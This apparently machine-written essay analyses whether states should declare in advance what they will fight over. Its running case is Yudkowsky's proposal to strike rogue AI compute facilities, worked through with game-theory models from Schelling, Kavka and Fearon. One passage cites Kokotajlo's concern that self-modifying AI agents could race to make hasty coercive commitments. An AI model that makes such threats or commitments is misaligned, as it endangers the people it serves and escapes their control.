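# Stating in advance when a great power will use force: credible commitment, deterrence and the case of AI compute facilities

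## The claim that states should say beforehand what they will fight over

In the study of war and diplomacy, a declaration is a statement that a state makes before a crisis about what it will answer with force. Whether states should make such statements is an old question. On 31 March 2023, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence for some twenty years, wrote that it is "important to be explicit, in advance," about whatever would cause one's own country or its allies to use military force. "Lack of clarity about this", he added, is how both world wars started.

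Yudkowsky was defending *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough* (2023), an article TIME had published two days earlier. In it, he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, the long computations that produce the most capable AI systems, and wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre in a country that stayed outside the agreement. Some readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He replied that he had meant conventional airstrikes, that the nuclear risk he had in mind would come from the other side's retaliation, and that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him.

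In his example, Britain, the United States and China come to believe that a large AI compute facility, a site with enough specialised chips to train the most capable systems, might kill everyone, while Russia starts building one. The three would destroy it even if they were certain that Russia would retaliate with nuclear weapons. If Russia assumes that its threat to retaliate will make them back down, but they feel bound to strike, the result is a nuclear war that a plain statement of their intentions beforehand might have prevented.

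President Harry Truman made this argument before Yudkowsky did, and he too appealed to the world wars. In his 1949 inaugural address, reprinted in the Congressional Record (1949), he said that if the United States and its partners could make it "sufficiently clear, in advance" that an armed attack would meet overwhelming force, the attack might never occur. That April, at the signing of the North Atlantic Treaty, which founded NATO, he said that such a treaty would have prevented both world wars if it had existed in 1914 and 1939 with the support of the nations represented there (Truman Library, 1949). Those nations included the United States, which had no alliance with Britain or France in either year. Truman's imagined past therefore differs from the real one in both how plainly the defenders spoke and how strong they were. Someone could accept his claim without believing that plain speech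 alone would have prevented the wars. Yudkowsky credits clarity alone, which is a much stronger claim about 1914 and 1939.

### Deterrence, capability and will

Deterrence means persuading another party not to act by making it expect to lose more than it gains by acting. Compellence, its counterpart, means making someone do what they would rather not do, such as stopping something they have already begun. The two differ largely in timing, which explains why Truman and Yudkowsky both wrote "in advance". A government that has not yet moved can quietly drop a plan and deny that it ever had one, but once it has sent troops or started building, it has to back down in public.

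*What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018), a RAND Corporation study for the US Army, makes the related point that an attack is much easier to discourage before anyone is planning it. Once an attack is close at hand, the would-be attacker has urgent reasons to go ahead, and backing down has drawbacks and risks of its own. An early declaration is meant to discourage attacks before they reach that stage.

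A defender can go about deterrence in two ways. In deterrence by denial it arranges matters so that the attempt will fail, usually by keeping strong forces near the place in question. In deterrence by punishment it makes the attacker pay somewhere else, for instance by bombing its cities, even if the attempt succeeds. The Royal Australian Navy's *Deterrence by Denial* (2025), a guide to the literature, dates the paired definitions to 1960, though the political scientist Glenn Snyder had put both terms in the title of a monograph the year before. Snyder thought denial the more persuasive of the two. An adversary can count the tanks on a border, but to estimate its likely punishment it has to guess at the defender's intentions. It follows that a declaration has more work to do where the defender relies on punishment. (In Yudkowsky's example the airstrike would be denial, since it removes the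 facility, and Russia's nuclear reply would be punishment.)

With either method, the adversary has to believe that the defender can carry out the stated response and would choose to. Strategists call these capability and will. The standard example of capability without will is "massive retaliation", the policy that US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced in 1954, under which the United States would answer even minor aggression against its allies with general nuclear war on the Soviet Union. Nobody doubted that the United States had the bombs, but using them would invite Soviet bombs in return. An American president would therefore have to choose between national suicide and surrendering the ally, and an enemy could reasonably bet on surrender. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, describes the search for a way out of this dilemma as a central problem of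 American foreign policy from the late 1940s to the present. Echevarria (2025), in *Weaponizing Risk*, finds a similar problem in the war in Ukraine, where NATO was less willing than Russia to accept risk and Russian deterrence weakened NATO's own.

A state that is willing to fight but lacks the capability fails to deter an attacker, because the attacker expects to win before any help arrives. Mazarr and colleagues conclude that a defender often needs enough local force to rule out a quick seizure, though it need not be able to win the local fight.

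A declaration can inform an adversary about the defender's will but cannot add to the defender's forces, so it matters most where that will is in doubt. Few governments doubt that a country will defend its own territory, but many have convinced themselves that it will abandon a distant ally. This is why theorists consider extended deterrence, the protection of third parties, the harder task. The same doubt could arise where a state's willingness to fight depends on a belief that its adversary does not share, which might be the case with the dangers of AI.

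### The argument in four premises

Neither Truman nor Yudkowsky set the reasoning out in steps. It seems to need four premises:

1. Some wars begin because one side misjudges what the other will fight over.
2. An early, explicit declaration corrects the misjudgement.
3. An adversary that no longer misjudges the matter holds back.
4. The costs of being explicit are smaller than the danger that it removes.

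Therefore, a state that would fight over something should say so first.

Premise 1 is modest because it covers only some wars. President Dwight Eisenhower had this kind of war in mind when he asked Congress for authority to defend Formosa, now usually called Taiwan, against Communist China. In the State Department's *Message From the President to the Congress, Washington, January 24, 1955* (1955), he warns that the Chinese leaders, "misjudging our firm purpose and national unity", might bring on a major crisis that even they would neither expect nor want. The premise would be doubtful if the records showed that leaders almost always read each other correctly and fought anyway. Mazarr and colleagues do not go that far, but they find that states attack out of opportunism less often than out of desperation, when they see a threat to their security or status. The premise still holds, but it applies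 to fewer wars, because a desperate government may have understood its enemy perfectly well.

Premise 2 requires the adversary to believe what a state says, but the adversary may suspect a bluff. Reiter traces this point to the economist Thomas Schelling, who compared states to people haggling over a price. A buyer who says her offer is final may be telling the truth, but the seller knows she would say the same if she were prepared to pay more. Likewise, a state that would never fight can make the same threats as one that would. Any case in which an adversary took a government's plain statement for a bluff counts against this premise. Perhaps because threats can be doubted in this way, the United States has seldom relied on words alone. Mazarr and colleagues note that in most cases it backed them with alliances, repeated statements by senior officials, military exercises and at least a symbolic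 force on the ground.

Premise 3 has serious known exceptions, even though it looks obvious. An adversary that believed the declaration and attacked anyway would be a counterexample, and Japan in 1941 comes close. Its leaders went to war despite powerful evidence, including direct threats, that the war would ruin them. Governments sometimes choose war because their other options look worse. When Soviet leaders considered invading Afghanistan in 1979, they were so afraid of losing a client state that they played down the risks. Mazarr and colleagues conclude that weakly motivated aggressors are easy to deter but that intensely motivated ones can be impossible to deter. If they are right, premise 3 holds for the first group but may fail for the second, however clear the declaration.

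However, the same researchers examined 39 cases since 1945 in which the United States led an effort to protect another country, and they identified no failure in which it had been entirely clear about its interests and intent. This supports premises 2 and 3 taken together, but less strongly than it seems to. The United States tends to speak most clearly about the places it cares about most, and it also stations troops there, so it is hard to tell whether the words or the troops deterred adversaries. Also, a researcher who already knows that deterrence failed can usually find something in the record that could have been clearer.

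Strategists disagree most about premise 4. Reiter argues that governments avoid binding themselves because they fear being dragged into "the wrong war", one they would have stayed out of if they had remained free to choose. Mazarr and colleagues add that steps to deter an attack can provoke one, and that it is extremely difficult to deter a major power while restraining an ally from provoking it. The premise fails if states that say beforehand what they will fight over end up in more such wars than their declarations prevent.

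Suppose there is a 10% chance that an adversary will start a war because it misjudges a state's intentions. A declaration has a 50% chance of correcting the misjudgement, and an adversary who has been corrected has a 50% chance of holding back. The declaration then lowers the risk of war by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. If it also raises the risk by three points, because it angers the adversary or emboldens an ally, the state should keep quiet. Nobody knows the true figures for any real crisis, but the example shows that someone can accept that misjudgement causes wars and that plain speech often corrects it, and still reject the claim that states should say beforehand what they will fight over.

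### Three questions that people run together

When a government says it will bomb a certain facility, a critic may object to its willingness to do so, to its saying so, or to the statement being too precise or too vague. Much of the quarrel over Yudkowsky's article mixed up the first two objections.

Readers argued about the article in the comments under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. One called bombing Chinese data centres suicidal and insisted that the United States should not be willing to do it. Another defended Yudkowsky, saying he was unusual only in being frank about what it would mean to treat advanced AI like nuclear proliferation. The first comment is about willingness to strike and the second is mostly about candour, so someone could consistently think the strikes insane and still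 think that a government determined to carry them out should announce it.

Yudkowsky relies on this separation himself when he writes that the allies should declare their intentions even if they were wrong to think the facility dangerous, because Russia would still need to know what they believed and how they would act. This seems right, but he treats the allies' willingness to strike as fixed, and a public pledge can strengthen it. A government that has told the world it will strike has more to lose by changing its mind, even when it should because its belief was false.

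Eisenhower's message shows that a government can decide separately how precise to be. Chinese forces had been shelling Quemoy, a small island near the mainland coast, since September 1954, and in January 1955 they seized another, Ichiang. Eisenhower wanted to "remove any doubt" about American readiness to fight for Formosa and the neighbouring Pescadores, and he named both. He was deliberately vague about the small islands closer to the mainland. He mentioned only "closely related localities", and said that he would use the authority only against what was recognisably part of an attack on the main islands, or a definite preliminary to one. Alexander writes in *Atomic War Over Quemoy?* that Dulles had concluded three days earlier that it was best "not to nail the flag to the mast" by publicly identifying which offshore islands the United States would defend. Congress passed the resolution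 by 410 votes to 3 in the House and 85 to 3 in the Senate.

A declaration can also be specific about the trigger but vague about the response, or the reverse. Mazarr and colleagues advise the United States to be specific about the actions it means to deter, but to be clear only about the "general scope" of its response. Yudkowsky instead specifies the response, a conventional airstrike, but describes the trigger only as a "large" facility, without giving a figure for the size. A Russian planner could believe the whole declaration and still not know whether a particular building would lead to an airstrike.

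## Warnings, threats and commitments

A planner who knows exactly where another government has drawn its line must still ask whether that government would want to fight once somebody crossed it. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, distinguishes a warning, which is a statement of what the speaker would do in any case, from a threat, which is a statement that the speaker will do something he would prefer not to do, made in the hope that the occasion never arises. A householder who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is giving a warning, because the call takes little effort and gets rid of him. A householder who says he will shoot is making a threat, because he would probably rather not shoot when the moment came.

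People commonly call warnings threats, but the two differ in practice. Someone who gives a true warning only has to convey the facts, and if the listener believes them, both sides avoid an outcome neither wanted. Someone who makes a threat has to explain why they would carry it out. The usual answer is a commitment, a step that changes the speaker's later choices so that carrying out the threat becomes the better option, or the only one.

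Schelling distinguishes defending one's own territory from defending an ally in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed that he had first calculated whether it was worth it. By contrast, going to war over Poland was a matter of policy, which a government could have decided either way.

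### A game with one challenger and one defender

Suppose a challenger is thinking of seizing an island. It gets 0 if it holds back, +2 if it seizes the island unopposed and −8 if the defender fights. The defender gets 0 if the challenger holds back and −5 if it fights. Its payoff from yielding depends on how much it cares about the island.

| Defender | Payoff from fighting | Payoff from yielding | If the challenger acts |
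|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | −5 | −3 | It yields |
| Reluctant, with a penalty of 3 for yielding | −5 | −6 | It fights |
| Determined | −5 | −10 | It fights |

The reluctant defender can threaten to fight, but a challenger that knows these numbers will ignore the threat, because the defender loses less by yielding. Now suppose the defender finds a way to lose a further 3 if it yields, perhaps because its prime minister has staked her career on keeping the island. It would now lose 6 by yielding and still only 5 by fighting, so it would fight, and a challenger that understands this will not challenge it. The defender gains by making yielding worse for itself, and it never suffers the extra loss because it never has to yield.

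A smaller penalty could leave the defender worse off. With a penalty of 1, the defender still yields and ends up with −4 instead of −3. The penalty has to be large enough to reverse the later choice (more than 2 in this example), and anything less is a loss the player imposes on itself. Schelling makes the same point with games of his own.

Even a large enough penalty is risky for the defender. If the challenger misreads the situation and acts anyway, the defender fights and gets −5, whereas without the penalty it would have yielded and got −3. If the challenger would certainly have acted without the commitment, then the commitment is worth making only if it has a better than 40% chance of working. At exactly 40%, the defender expects to lose 0.6 × 5 = 3, the same as without the commitment.

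The determined defender would rather fight than yield, so it needs no penalty, only for the challenger to believe that it will fight. If the challenger doesn't believe this, it acts and gets −8 while the defender gets −5, though both would have got 0 if the challenger had not acted. This is the war that Truman and Yudkowsky wanted to prevent. A plain statement beforehand could help prevent it, but the reluctant defender has every reason to make the same statement.

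If the challenger puts the chance of a fight at p, acting is worth 2(1 − p) − 8p = 2 − 10p, which is negative once p exceeds 20%. So the challenger can think the defender is probably bluffing and still hold back. But if it thinks only one such defender in ten is determined, it will act, and a tenth of the time it will get a war. A determined defender therefore has reason to look for a costly signal, an act that a bluffing state would not find worth imitating.

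### How states take away their own choices

An army can commit itself to fighting by burning the bridge behind it, an old tactic. The enemy can then no longer hope that it will retreat if they keep advancing. Schelling thought that Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader on Formosa, had done something similar when he moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, one of the islands that Eisenhower had avoided naming. Chiang could hardly have evacuated them under fire, so they would have had to fight, and the United States would probably have had to help them.

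The roughly 7,000 American soldiers garrisoned in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but they could, in Schelling's words, "die heroically, dramatically", in a way that guaranteed the fighting would not end there. Governments can also give up a decision in advance by law. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government ordered it, and to treat any order to stop as false. Schelling guessed that its purpose was discipline and morale, but an enemy who knew of it would have had less reason to hope for a quick surrender.

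Reputation is a more common stake. Schelling read the Formosa resolution of 1955 as a "public ritual" by which the United States obliged itself to fight, so that backing down would mean an intolerable loss of prestige. This loss is the penalty of 3 in the game. Political scientists call such a loss an audience cost when it falls on the leader who made the public threat. Schelling also wrote that no state can incur a genuine commitment "by purely verbal means", which is in tension with his praise for a resolution. He seems to have meant that casual words are too easy to take back, unlike a solemn vote of Congress together with a treaty. He added that such resolutions would lose value if Congress passed them for every small piece of the world.

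Loopholes weaken a commitment because the adversary expects the state to use them. The West had a sharply defined obligation to hold West Berlin and only a vague one towards the city as a whole. When the Berlin Wall went up, Western governments decided that their obligation did not require force, and Schelling suspected that the Soviets had expected this. In *The Strategy of Conflict* he suggested that the ambiguous treatment of Quemoy in the Formosa resolution might be another loophole, though Dulles had wanted the ambiguity.

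A state may have to draw an arbitrary line to close loopholes. Because it cannot observe intentions, it has to attach its threat to a visible act, even one that is harmless in itself. Schelling's example is a penalty for carrying weapons rather than for using them. Where the forbidden act comes in stages, he preferred a small punishment at each stage to one enormous punishment at the end, because the adversary can more easily believe the smaller threat and the defender can show early that it will carry out its threats. However, an adversary can also divide its advance into steps too small to justify the only punishment threatened.

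Reiter doubts that states bind themselves in these ways, but the logic is sound where they do. A state that has bound itself also no longer needs to bluff, because it would now fight anyway. Its announcement is therefore a true warning and, like any warning, is useless if it arrives too late.

### Secret commitments and late ones

Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) features a commitment of this sort. The Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine that will automatically set off enough nuclear explosions to destroy humanity if anyone attacks. According to Reiter, Kubrick recruited Schelling as an adviser on nuclear weapons, and Schelling had been thinking about the logic of such machines for years. In the film, the Soviet leadership has switched the machine on but not yet told the world, because the premier planned to announce it the following Monday. Before then, a deranged American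 general orders his bombers to attack. Dr. Strangelove, the American president's adviser, points out that the machine loses its whole purpose if it is kept secret.

The island game supports his point. Suppose the reluctant defender adopts its penalty of 3 but tells nobody. The challenger still expects it to yield, so the penalty does not deter the challenger from acting. The defender then fights, because the penalty has made yielding worse than fighting. It loses 5 instead of the 3 it would have lost by yielding without the penalty, and the challenger loses 8 over an island it would have left alone if it had known.

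A late announcement fails for much the same reason. Once the challenger has landed, it is too late for it to stay home, and unless it can still withdraw with little loss, a new penalty on the defender for not fighting only makes a fight more likely. Schelling concluded that the best defence against a threat is to act before anyone makes it. If acting takes too long, a state can commit itself first, for instance by starting an invasion with a small advance force. The force may be far too weak to win, but once it has landed, the invader would lose too much face by withdrawing it. The invader can then prepare the main force without fear of a threat meant only to deter.

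If a committed threat fails, it has nothing left to deter, so both sides would like to undo the commitment. Schelling thought they might still be unable to, because each way of undoing it leads to a different settlement and they disagree about which to use. The side that made the threat also has to find an excuse that saves its reputation.

The film also shows a danger that announcing the Soviet machine would not have removed. The machine would have retaliated even for an attack that the American president never ordered. Schelling wrote that a state could sensibly arrange to be forced to carry out a terrible threat, but only if it could be sure that the other side understood the consequences and had control over itself. An irrevocable commitment deters calculating governments, but it also means that the threat is carried out after an accident.

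### Intending to do what one would rather not do

A government with no bridge to burn might try simply making up its mind to fight. The American philosopher Gregory Kavka showed that this is stranger than it sounds. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nuclear power that wants to prevent an attack by its rival and fears that spies or leaks would expose a bluff. It is in what he calls a Special Deterrent Situation, which means that it correctly believes four things:

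1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust attack, it probably has to intend to harm innocent people in return.
2. That intention would very likely prevent the attack.
3. The retaliation would do roughly as much harm as the attack, or less.
4. If the attack came anyway, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

It seems right for this government to form the intention, since doing so will probably save millions of lives and harm nobody, but wrong to carry it out, since by then there is nobody left to deter. For deterrent intentions, Kavka rejects the assumption most moralists make, often without saying so, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. An ordinary intention matters mainly because of the act it leads to. A deterrent intention affects other people even if the government never acts on it, as happens when deterrence succeeds.

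He then argues that a rational and moral government cannot form the intention at all, however useful it would be. It can pledge to retaliate, but it knows that it will have conclusive reasons not to, and no one can really intend to do something without seeing some reason to do it. He later devised a puzzle that isolates this difficulty. A donor offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin in the morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and you get the money for the intention, whether or not you drink. In the morning you would have no reason to drink it, and since you know that at midnight, it is hard to see how you could intend to.

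The philosopher Anthony Kenny held that the intention is wrong because the act is wrong. David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it is rational to form the intention, it is rational to act on it. The reluctant defender shows the appeal of Gauthier's view. With no penalty and no threat, it gets −3. If a sincere threat would deter the challenger 90% of the time, making one raises the defender's expected payoff to 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5. But the defender can make a sincere threat only if it is prepared to fight in the remaining 10% of cases. Gauthier thought that a rational agent would see this and fight.

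Gauthier later withdrew the argument. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) compares threats with promises between two farmers. If I sincerely promise to help with your harvest and you help with mine, I am normally better off even after I keep my word. When a threat fails, I have learned that making it was a mistake, and carrying it out leaves me worse off than if I had never made it. In the island game, the defender who fights gets −5 and the one who never threatened gets −3. Gauthier therefore concluded that it is rational to keep most promises but normally irrational to carry out failed threats. This seems right about the moment of decision, but it means that a perfectly rational defender cannot sincerely threaten to fight, and so gets −3.

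Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, argues that the two judgements need not agree, because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts. The first can be right and the second wrong, even though the first may cause the second if deterrence fails. This is the simplest answer and probably the best, although it does not explain how a clear-headed government could form the intention. A government can make its threat credible without that intention by cutting off its own retreat or staking its reputation. A defender that faces a penalty of 3 for yielding has an ordinary reason to fight when the time comes, so, as Lewis observes, the paradox doesn't arise.

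The puzzle doesn't arise for warnings either, since the determined defender intends to do what it will have good reason to do. Much of the puzzle therefore doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's example, at least on the allies' side, because he supposes that they would rather strike and suffer retaliation than let the facility run.

Lewis also thought that the paradox had nothing to do with the nuclear deterrence of his own day. After an attack, an American president would not know how much of the country had survived, or whether a counterstrike might save what was left by destroying the enemy's remaining missiles. His plan could be to retaliate only if doing so served some purpose, and Lewis thought that would frighten any enemy enough. The 20% threshold in the island game supports him, since a challenger can be deterred without being sure of a fight. But the threshold rises with the prize. A challenger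 that stood to gain 32 instead of 2 would act unless it thought a fight at least 80% likely, so a vague chance of retaliation would not deter it.

### When both sides commit

Only the defender could bind itself in the island game, but real adversaries can usually both bind themselves. The result may resemble the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Suppose two states, A and B, each demand that the other withdraw its ships from a strait. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

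| | B stands firm | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A stands firm | −100, −100 | +5, −5 |
| A yields | −5, +5 | 0, 0 |

A should yield if it knows that B will stand firm, and stand firm if it knows that B will yield. Suppose neither knows what the other will do, and let p be the chance that B stands firm. Standing firm is then worth 5(1 − p) − 100p to A, and yielding is worth −5p. These are equal when p is 5%. The game therefore has a mixed equilibrium, in which each side stands firm at random 5% of the time and neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. They collide with a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, and each loses 0.25 on average.

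If A publicly and irrevocably commits itself to standing firm, B can choose only between −5 and −100, so B yields and A gets +5. Schelling imagines a society in which the words "cross my heart" bind the speaker absolutely. Bargaining there would end as soon as one party made an offer and said the words. The other party would have what lawyers call the last clear chance to avoid a collision, and would have to take it.

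He then supposes that the two sides bargain by letter. A letter binds its writer as soon as it is signed, but the other side learns of it only when it arrives, so each may sign before hearing from the other. If A thinks there is a chance r that B has already signed, and that B will otherwise yield, the calculation is the same as before, and signing is worthwhile only if r is below 5%. The obvious way to keep r low is to sign very early, before B has thought of it, but B can reason the same way. If each signs without warning 20% of the time instead of 5%, the chance of a collision rises from 0.25% to 4%, and each side now expects to lose 4.

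Economists have formalized this in models of bargaining. In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, two rational bargainers can both commit themselves to incompatible demands and end in deadlock. Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen extended the idea in 2008 with a model in which a bargainer gives up little by trying to commit, but each attempt succeeds only with probability q. Both sides try, and they end in conflict with probability q², which is 81% if q is 90%.

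That figure would be far too pessimistic for most confrontations between nuclear powers. Parties who fail to agree on a price lose only the deal, whereas each side loses 100 in a collision in the strait. With those payoffs, it makes sense for a state to try to commit against a rival who is also trying only if attempts succeed less than 5% of the time. Schelling also noted that the danger of simultaneous commitment is a reason not to commit. Fear of a collision slows the race to commit only when states realize that their rivals are trying to commit too.

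Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, worries that some agents would commit themselves too hastily. He calls these agents consequentialists, meaning that they choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. If a rival has already committed itself, such an agent will accept a payoff of −5 to avoid −100, even if the rival committed purely to exploit it. That makes it a tempting target. It also has good reason to commit first, perhaps before it has learned much about the rival. Kokotajlo had in mind advanced AI systems that can modify themselves, and described his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held". States differ from these agents in ways that help, since they bear grudges and their parliaments are slow. But a government that hurries to announce its position so that the other side will have to give way is also racing to commit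 first.

States can also drift into war in stages. Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, models a state that holds some territory and must decide how many troops to mobilise without knowing how much its rival values that territory. The rival then decides whether to mobilise too. Mobilising costs money, but it also raises a state's chance of winning and so makes it more willing to fight. A rival that values the territory little does nothing, and one that values it extremely highly mobilises so many troops that the holder gives up. A rival between these extremes mobilises enough troops to make fighting worthwhile but too few to make the holder yield, and it attacks with certainty.

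By the eve of the fighting, neither side misunderstands the other. Slantchev concludes that a war of this kind "does not occur by mistake", even though uncertainty at the start led the two sides into it. A declaration at that point would tell them nothing new. To help, it would have to come before they mobilised, while the state holding the territory was still unsure how much its rival wanted it.

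## How a declaration changes what an adversary believes

The American political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that a government cannot rely on asking what its rival would fight over, because the rival often has a reason to exaggerate, and both sides know it. His argument starts from the fact that war is expensive.

### The bargain that both sides would prefer

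Suppose two states, A and B, are dividing $100, and either can go to war instead. War costs each state $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each side, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

More generally, suppose A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost A and B shares cA and cB of the prize. Both then prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − cA and p + cB. The width of this bargaining range is the total cost of the war, cA + cB, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. An imbalance of power shifts the range but doesn't eliminate it. If A had an 80% chance of winning, it would accept only a deal worth more than $60, and B would still rather take anything above zero than fight.

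The result assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling and that they can divide the prize or make up for an uneven division with money or concessions elsewhere. Fearon thinks these conditions usually hold. Even in the dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, the two candidates could in principle have alternated, but domestic politics ruled that out.

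Governments can miss the bargain if both expect to win. If each is sure of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. But rational governments would realise that their estimates can't both be right, and could share information to correct them. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Russia therefore saw little need to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan was willing to compromise and had better intelligence about both armies, but it could not usefully share what it knew. The Russians had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, and explaining the plan of attack would have helped them defeat it.

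Two states can also go to war while agreeing completely about their strength. Suppose A can seize part of the $100, and B must then accept the loss or fight at even odds. A's war costs are still $20, but B's may be $10 or $30, and only B knows which. If its costs are $10, B will fight unless it keeps at least $40, but if they are $30, it will settle for $20. A can therefore take $60 safely, or take $80 and risk a war that is worth only $30 to it. If A thinks there is a 70% chance that B's costs are high, taking $80 is worth 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 = $65 on average. That is more than the safe $60, so A takes $80 and accepts a 30% risk of war.

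Now suppose B makes an announcement first. If its costs are low, it would like to say so, because A would take only $60 if it believed B. But if its costs are high, B can gain $20 by saying the same thing. A realises this and takes $80 whatever B says. Fearon proves a general version: if an announcement costs nothing and A does not choose its demands at random, A makes the same demand, and the risk of war is the same, as if B had said nothing. This is a serious problem for premise 2 of the argument for declarations, that an explicit declaration corrects a misjudgement.

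### Wars that no statement of resolve would prevent

Fearon's other cause of war can arise even when neither side has secrets. Suppose A and B will divide $100 this year and another $100 next year, and a war this year would settle both divisions. A is growing stronger, so B's chance of winning a war would fall from 70% this year to 25% next year. War still costs each side $20.

If B fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 20 = $120. If it waits, it can get at most $105, made up of all $100 this year and $5 next year, because by then a war would be worth only 0.25 × 100 − 20 = $5 to B and A would have no reason to offer more. So B attacks. Both sides would do better with a deal that gave B $100 now and $30 next year, since B would get $130 instead of $120 and A would get $70 instead of $40. A would promise this, but B knows that A would break the promise once it was strong enough.

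Here, each state knows the other's strength, costs and aims perfectly, so announcing what either would fight for adds no information. B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. A commitment could prevent the attack. If B could bind itself to fight next year unless it received $30, A would pay, because keeping $70 is better for A than a war worth $55. B could then safely wait. B's pledge would be a threat in the narrow sense, since when the time came B would rather accept $10 than fight for $5. A could also prevent the attack by limiting its own growth.

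A large advantage from striking first creates a similar difficulty. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but who cannot trust each other not to shoot them in the back. He doubts that this advantage often causes wars by itself, but it narrows the range of deals both sides would keep. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that such commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks).

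### What a challenger can infer from a declaration

When the problem is private information, a declaration may help, and the island game shows how much. The challenger has 2 to gain and 8 to lose, so it holds back if it thinks the chance of a fight is above 20%. Suppose it starts out believing the chance is 10%. This is like facing one defender picked at random from 100 who look alike from outside, of whom ten are determined and ninety are reluctant.

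If all 100 defenders declare that they will fight, the challenger still puts the chance that any one of them will at 10%, because only ten are determined. If all ten determined defenders declare but only one in five of the 90 reluctant ones does, there are 28 declarations, ten of them true. The chance that a declaration is true is then 10/28, or about 36%, which is enough to deter the challenger.

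| Reluctant defenders that declare | Total declarations | Chance that a declarer would fight | What the challenger does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 90 | 10 | 100% | Holds back |
| 18 of 90 | 28 | 36% | Holds back |
| 40 of 90 | 50 | 20% | Is indifferent |
| 60 of 90 | 70 | 14% | Acts |
| 90 of 90 | 100 | 10% | Acts |

Deterrence therefore fails once more than 40 of the 90 reluctant defenders (about 44%) are bluffing. With fewer bluffers than that, a declaration can work even when most of the states making it are bluffing. For example, with 18 bluffers, nearly two-thirds of declarations are false.

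But if declaring carries no penalty, the number of bluffers won't stay at 18. A reluctant defender that stays quiet reveals its reluctance, because every determined defender declares, so it loses the island and gets −3. If it declared, it would keep the island and get 0. More reluctant defenders will therefore declare, until the challenger ignores declarations. A declaration is informative only if something discourages reluctant defenders from making it.

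The challenger's starting belief also matters. If it thought that only two defenders in 100 were determined, and one reluctant defender in five bluffed, a declaration would leave it thinking the chance that the defender was determined was about 9%, which is too low to deter it. With that starting belief, deterrence would fail if more than about 8% of reluctant defenders bluffed. A state that others already suspect of caring little about a distant ally therefore needs a declaration that is much harder to fake.

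### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon lists five ways in which leaders commonly make their announcements costly: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties, supporting troops abroad and making it politically damaging at home to break their word. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) sorts such costs into two types, tying hands, in which a leader arranges to suffer later if he backs down, and sinking costs, in which he spends something now that he won't recover whatever happens.

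To compare the two in the island game, suppose one challenger in 20 is desperate and will attack even if it is sure of a fight. The others are ordinary challengers with the payoffs above.

The first method is sinking costs, for example by building an expensive monument on the island that is useless in battle. If the monument convinces ordinary challengers, a reluctant defender that builds one loses the island only to desperate challengers, so its expected loss falls from 3 to 0.15, not counting the monument's price. It will therefore refuse to build a monument that costs more than 2.85. A determined defender will pay 2.9, because its expected loss is then 2.9 + 0.05 × 5 = 3.15, compared with 5 from the certain war it would face without the monument. At that price only determined defenders build the monument, so challengers can tell the two types apart. War breaks out only when a desperate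 challenger meets a determined defender, which happens 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5% of the time.

Suppose the defender can instead make a public pledge that carries the earlier penalty of 3 for yielding. Even a reluctant defender would then fight, so ordinary challengers don't challenge. All 100 defenders make the pledge, and each expects to lose only 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. But desperate challengers still challenge, and every defender now fights them, so war breaks out 5% of the time, ten times as often as with the monument.

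This example reproduces Fearon's main results. Leaders in his models never bluff, meaning that they never tie their hands or sink costs and then fail to respond to a challenge. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war than sinking costs does. A state loses nothing by making a pledge that works, but pledges also make states fight when they would otherwise have given way.

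In this example, the pledge is still better than silence. If no defender signals, every challenger acts, because a 10% chance of a fight is below its threshold. One defender in ten then fights, so the risk of war is 10%. If one challenger in five were desperate, the risk would be 20% with pledges and 10% without them. Each defender would still want to pledge, since it would expect to lose 1 with the pledge and at least 3 without it. In general, binding declarations make war likelier in this game when the share of challengers that nothing can deter is larger than the share of defenders that would have fought anyway. A government could therefore serve its own interests by drawing a red line and still make war more likely.

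Slantchev objects that few military actions are pure sunk costs, since mobilising also ties a state's hands. In his model of mobilisation, states can bluff, which the logic of Fearon's models rules out. Fearon himself called it a puzzle that bluffing sometimes occurs in practice.

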